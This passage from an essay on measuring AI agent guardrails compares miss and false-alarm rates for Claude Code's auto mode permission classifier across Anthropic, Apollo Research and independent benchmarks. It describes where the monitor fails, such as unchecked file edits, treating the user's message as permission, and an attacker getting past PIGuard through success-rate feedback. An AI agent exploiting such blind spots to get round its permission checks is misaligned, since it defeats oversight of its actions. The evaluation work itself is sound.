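In another test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then revised the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The extra context makes a real improvement plausible, but a stricter threshold could also lower the miss rate, so a fair comparison should also report the false-alarm rate.

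Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate work. But that figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms. At the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked calls.

### Independent tests of auto mode

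In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. A typical request is to cancel a user's old jobs for a range of ticket numbers. The same system contains other people's similar jobs, and an action counts as unsafe if it touches any of those jobs.

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%, interval 74% to 87%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). It therefore blocked a slightly smaller share of unsafe actions (19%) than of safe ones, so on this benchmark it did no better than blocking actions at random.

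Auto mode missed unsafe actions partly because it lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check. The benchmark stores its lists of jobs and other resources in such files, and 51 of the missed actions were direct edits to them. On the 160 actions the classifier did check, it caught 30% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent without permission checks. It safely completed 38 of 128 tasks that way and 42 with auto mode, a small difference for single runs.

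In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the benchmark with a newer version of Claude Code. Auto mode missed 13 of 24 unsafe actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 safe ones (37%). Yang and colleagues then replayed the recorded actions with changes to the checker or the request. Both changes in the table greatly reduced misses:

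| Change | Unsafe actions missed, before and after | Safe actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model as the checker | 10 of 24, then 1 of 24 | 10%, then 60% |
| Permitted scope stated in the request | 16 of 24, then 2 of 24 | 42%, then 2% |

The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to give a verdict every time a case reached the slower second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so misses fell only because the checker blocked far more. A paper that reported only misses would have presented this setup as a better guardrail. The false-alarm rates in that row come from 224 safe actions in a separate set of prompt-injection tasks.

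Yang and colleagues reduced both errors by adding a sentence to each request that stated its scope, for example that the agent may delete only the user's own files from one project. They wrote these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so real users would probably give less complete instructions.

The "before" figures also show how much a checker can vary between runs. The same model, tested on the same 24 actions on three occasions, had 13, 10 and 16 misses.

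### Why the miss rates differ so much

Most of the tests give a miss rate, but only three have a false-alarm rate from similar data:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed | False-alarm rate on similar harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions at Anthropic, March | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic data thefts, March | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Planted commands, August | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
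| Apollo Research's attacks, August | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | 24 | 54% | 37% |

The synthetic thefts have no matched false-alarm rate because ordinary tool calls don't resemble them closely enough. Legitimate uploads and code pushes to outside services would be a better comparison because they look more like theft, and they would probably cause more false alarms.

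The tests differ in how obvious the danger is. The planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. In the ambiguous requests, the same command can be safe or unsafe depending on who owns the file. For this reason, Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%.

The checker may also lack the information it needs. Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that 132 of 143 unsafe actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. No checker could have had access to those rules, although a cautious one could have referred the action to the user. Anthropic describes a related weakness in its own data, where in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

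Some of the gap comes from what each test counts. Ji and colleagues include file edits that never reach the classifier, and without those edits their miss rate falls from 81% to 70%. The classifier also changed. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Claude Sonnet 5 in the test by Yang and colleagues, and Anthropic had strengthened it in between. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes a version of auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so that version's results describe a different guardrail from the one Anthropic provides.

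Auto mode's miss rate depends on how precise the instructions are and whether the work involves shared systems. A developer who gives precise instructions in a private project may see a miss rate below the 17% in Anthropic's data. Someone who gives vague instructions about shared servers should expect many more misses, and the two independent tests are a better guide for that case.

### Objections to fuller reporting

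Some guardrails answer only yes or no. According to *Taxonomy*, another page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, several types of guardrail in its library never return a score. Researchers can often recover a score, and so a threshold to vary, from an open model's output probabilities, as Liu did for LLM judges and *TWGuard* (2026) does for a guardrail adapted to Taiwanese usage. If a product hides its probabilities, they can vary the prompt instead. Auto mode's two stages have very different operating points, although their prompts differ only in the final instruction.

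If a guardrail really has only one setting, researchers can adjust its competitors to match it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens genetic designs for biological risks, compares a gate that outputs scores with language models that don't. It allows the gate no more false alarms than each model raised. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms and caught 37.9% of dangerous designs, while the gate, also limited to zero false alarms, caught 63%.

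That is the right method, but the comparison is still uneven. Opus gave a verdict on only 29 of 100 dangerous designs and caught 11 of those, while the gate's rate covers all 100. If we count refusals as flags, Opus caught 82 dangerous designs and flagged 18 harmless ones. The gate still does better, because it caught all 100 with 12 false alarms.

Closed products are harder to test. *Ajar* (2026) compares defences that limit what an agent can do, but its researchers could test auto mode only inside Claude Code. They had to get the agent to propose each call, and it never proposed some of them, so auto mode has results on fewer cases than the other defences. When this happens, a comparison should use only the cases that every guardrail judged. The wording of the test can also affect the results. When the researchers put the instruction to make the call in the user's message, auto mode allowed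 every call, presumably because it treated the message as permission.

Fuller reporting often costs only a little more. A curve needs no extra runs if the guardrail outputs scores, because one score per item is enough for every threshold. Trying several prompts or measuring task completion requires new runs. Ji and colleagues spent $16.09 and about six hours on their full test of auto mode, so testing five settings the same way would have cost about $80. Larger benchmarks and more expensive agents would raise that figure considerably.

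Replaying recorded actions, as Yang and colleagues did, takes less compute than running the agent again. A replay can't show how the agent would respond to a block, so it works best for finding two or three settings worth testing in full. Collecting realistic dangerous actions may take more work than running the tests. Anthropic had only 52 in March, and no choice of metric can make up for a sample that small.

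Many readers want one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, leads its guardrail comparison with F1 averaged over three datasets and shows false alarms on a later chart. Average F1 makes guardrails easy to rank but doesn't show how strict each one is. A comparison of catch rates at a stated false-alarm rate is just as short, such as "At 1% false alarms, A catches 60% and B catches 30%." It can still mislead users who would choose another setting, so the full curve should be easy to find.

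The last objection, that published thresholds may help attackers, is a real concern for some rules. If a company announces that its agent can transfer up to $900 without approval, a thief will ask for $899. An open detector carries a similar risk, because an attacker can download it and rewrite an attack until it scores just below the published threshold.

A company can publish its guardrail's error rates, and even the whole ROC curve, without revealing the threshold it uses. Hiding the threshold also gives limited protection. The attacker in *AutoDojo* got past PIGuard using only the success rate of each attempt as feedback. Anthropic already lets any user print auto mode's default rules, which are probably more useful to an attacker than a threshold would be.

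Releasing individual test items carries more risk, because an attack with a low score is a working example for others to copy. Researchers can publish the scores and labels, and share the text of the attacks only with people who need to check the results. Apollo Research went further and withheld some of its attacks from Anthropic, which also prevented Anthropic from tuning the classifier to them.
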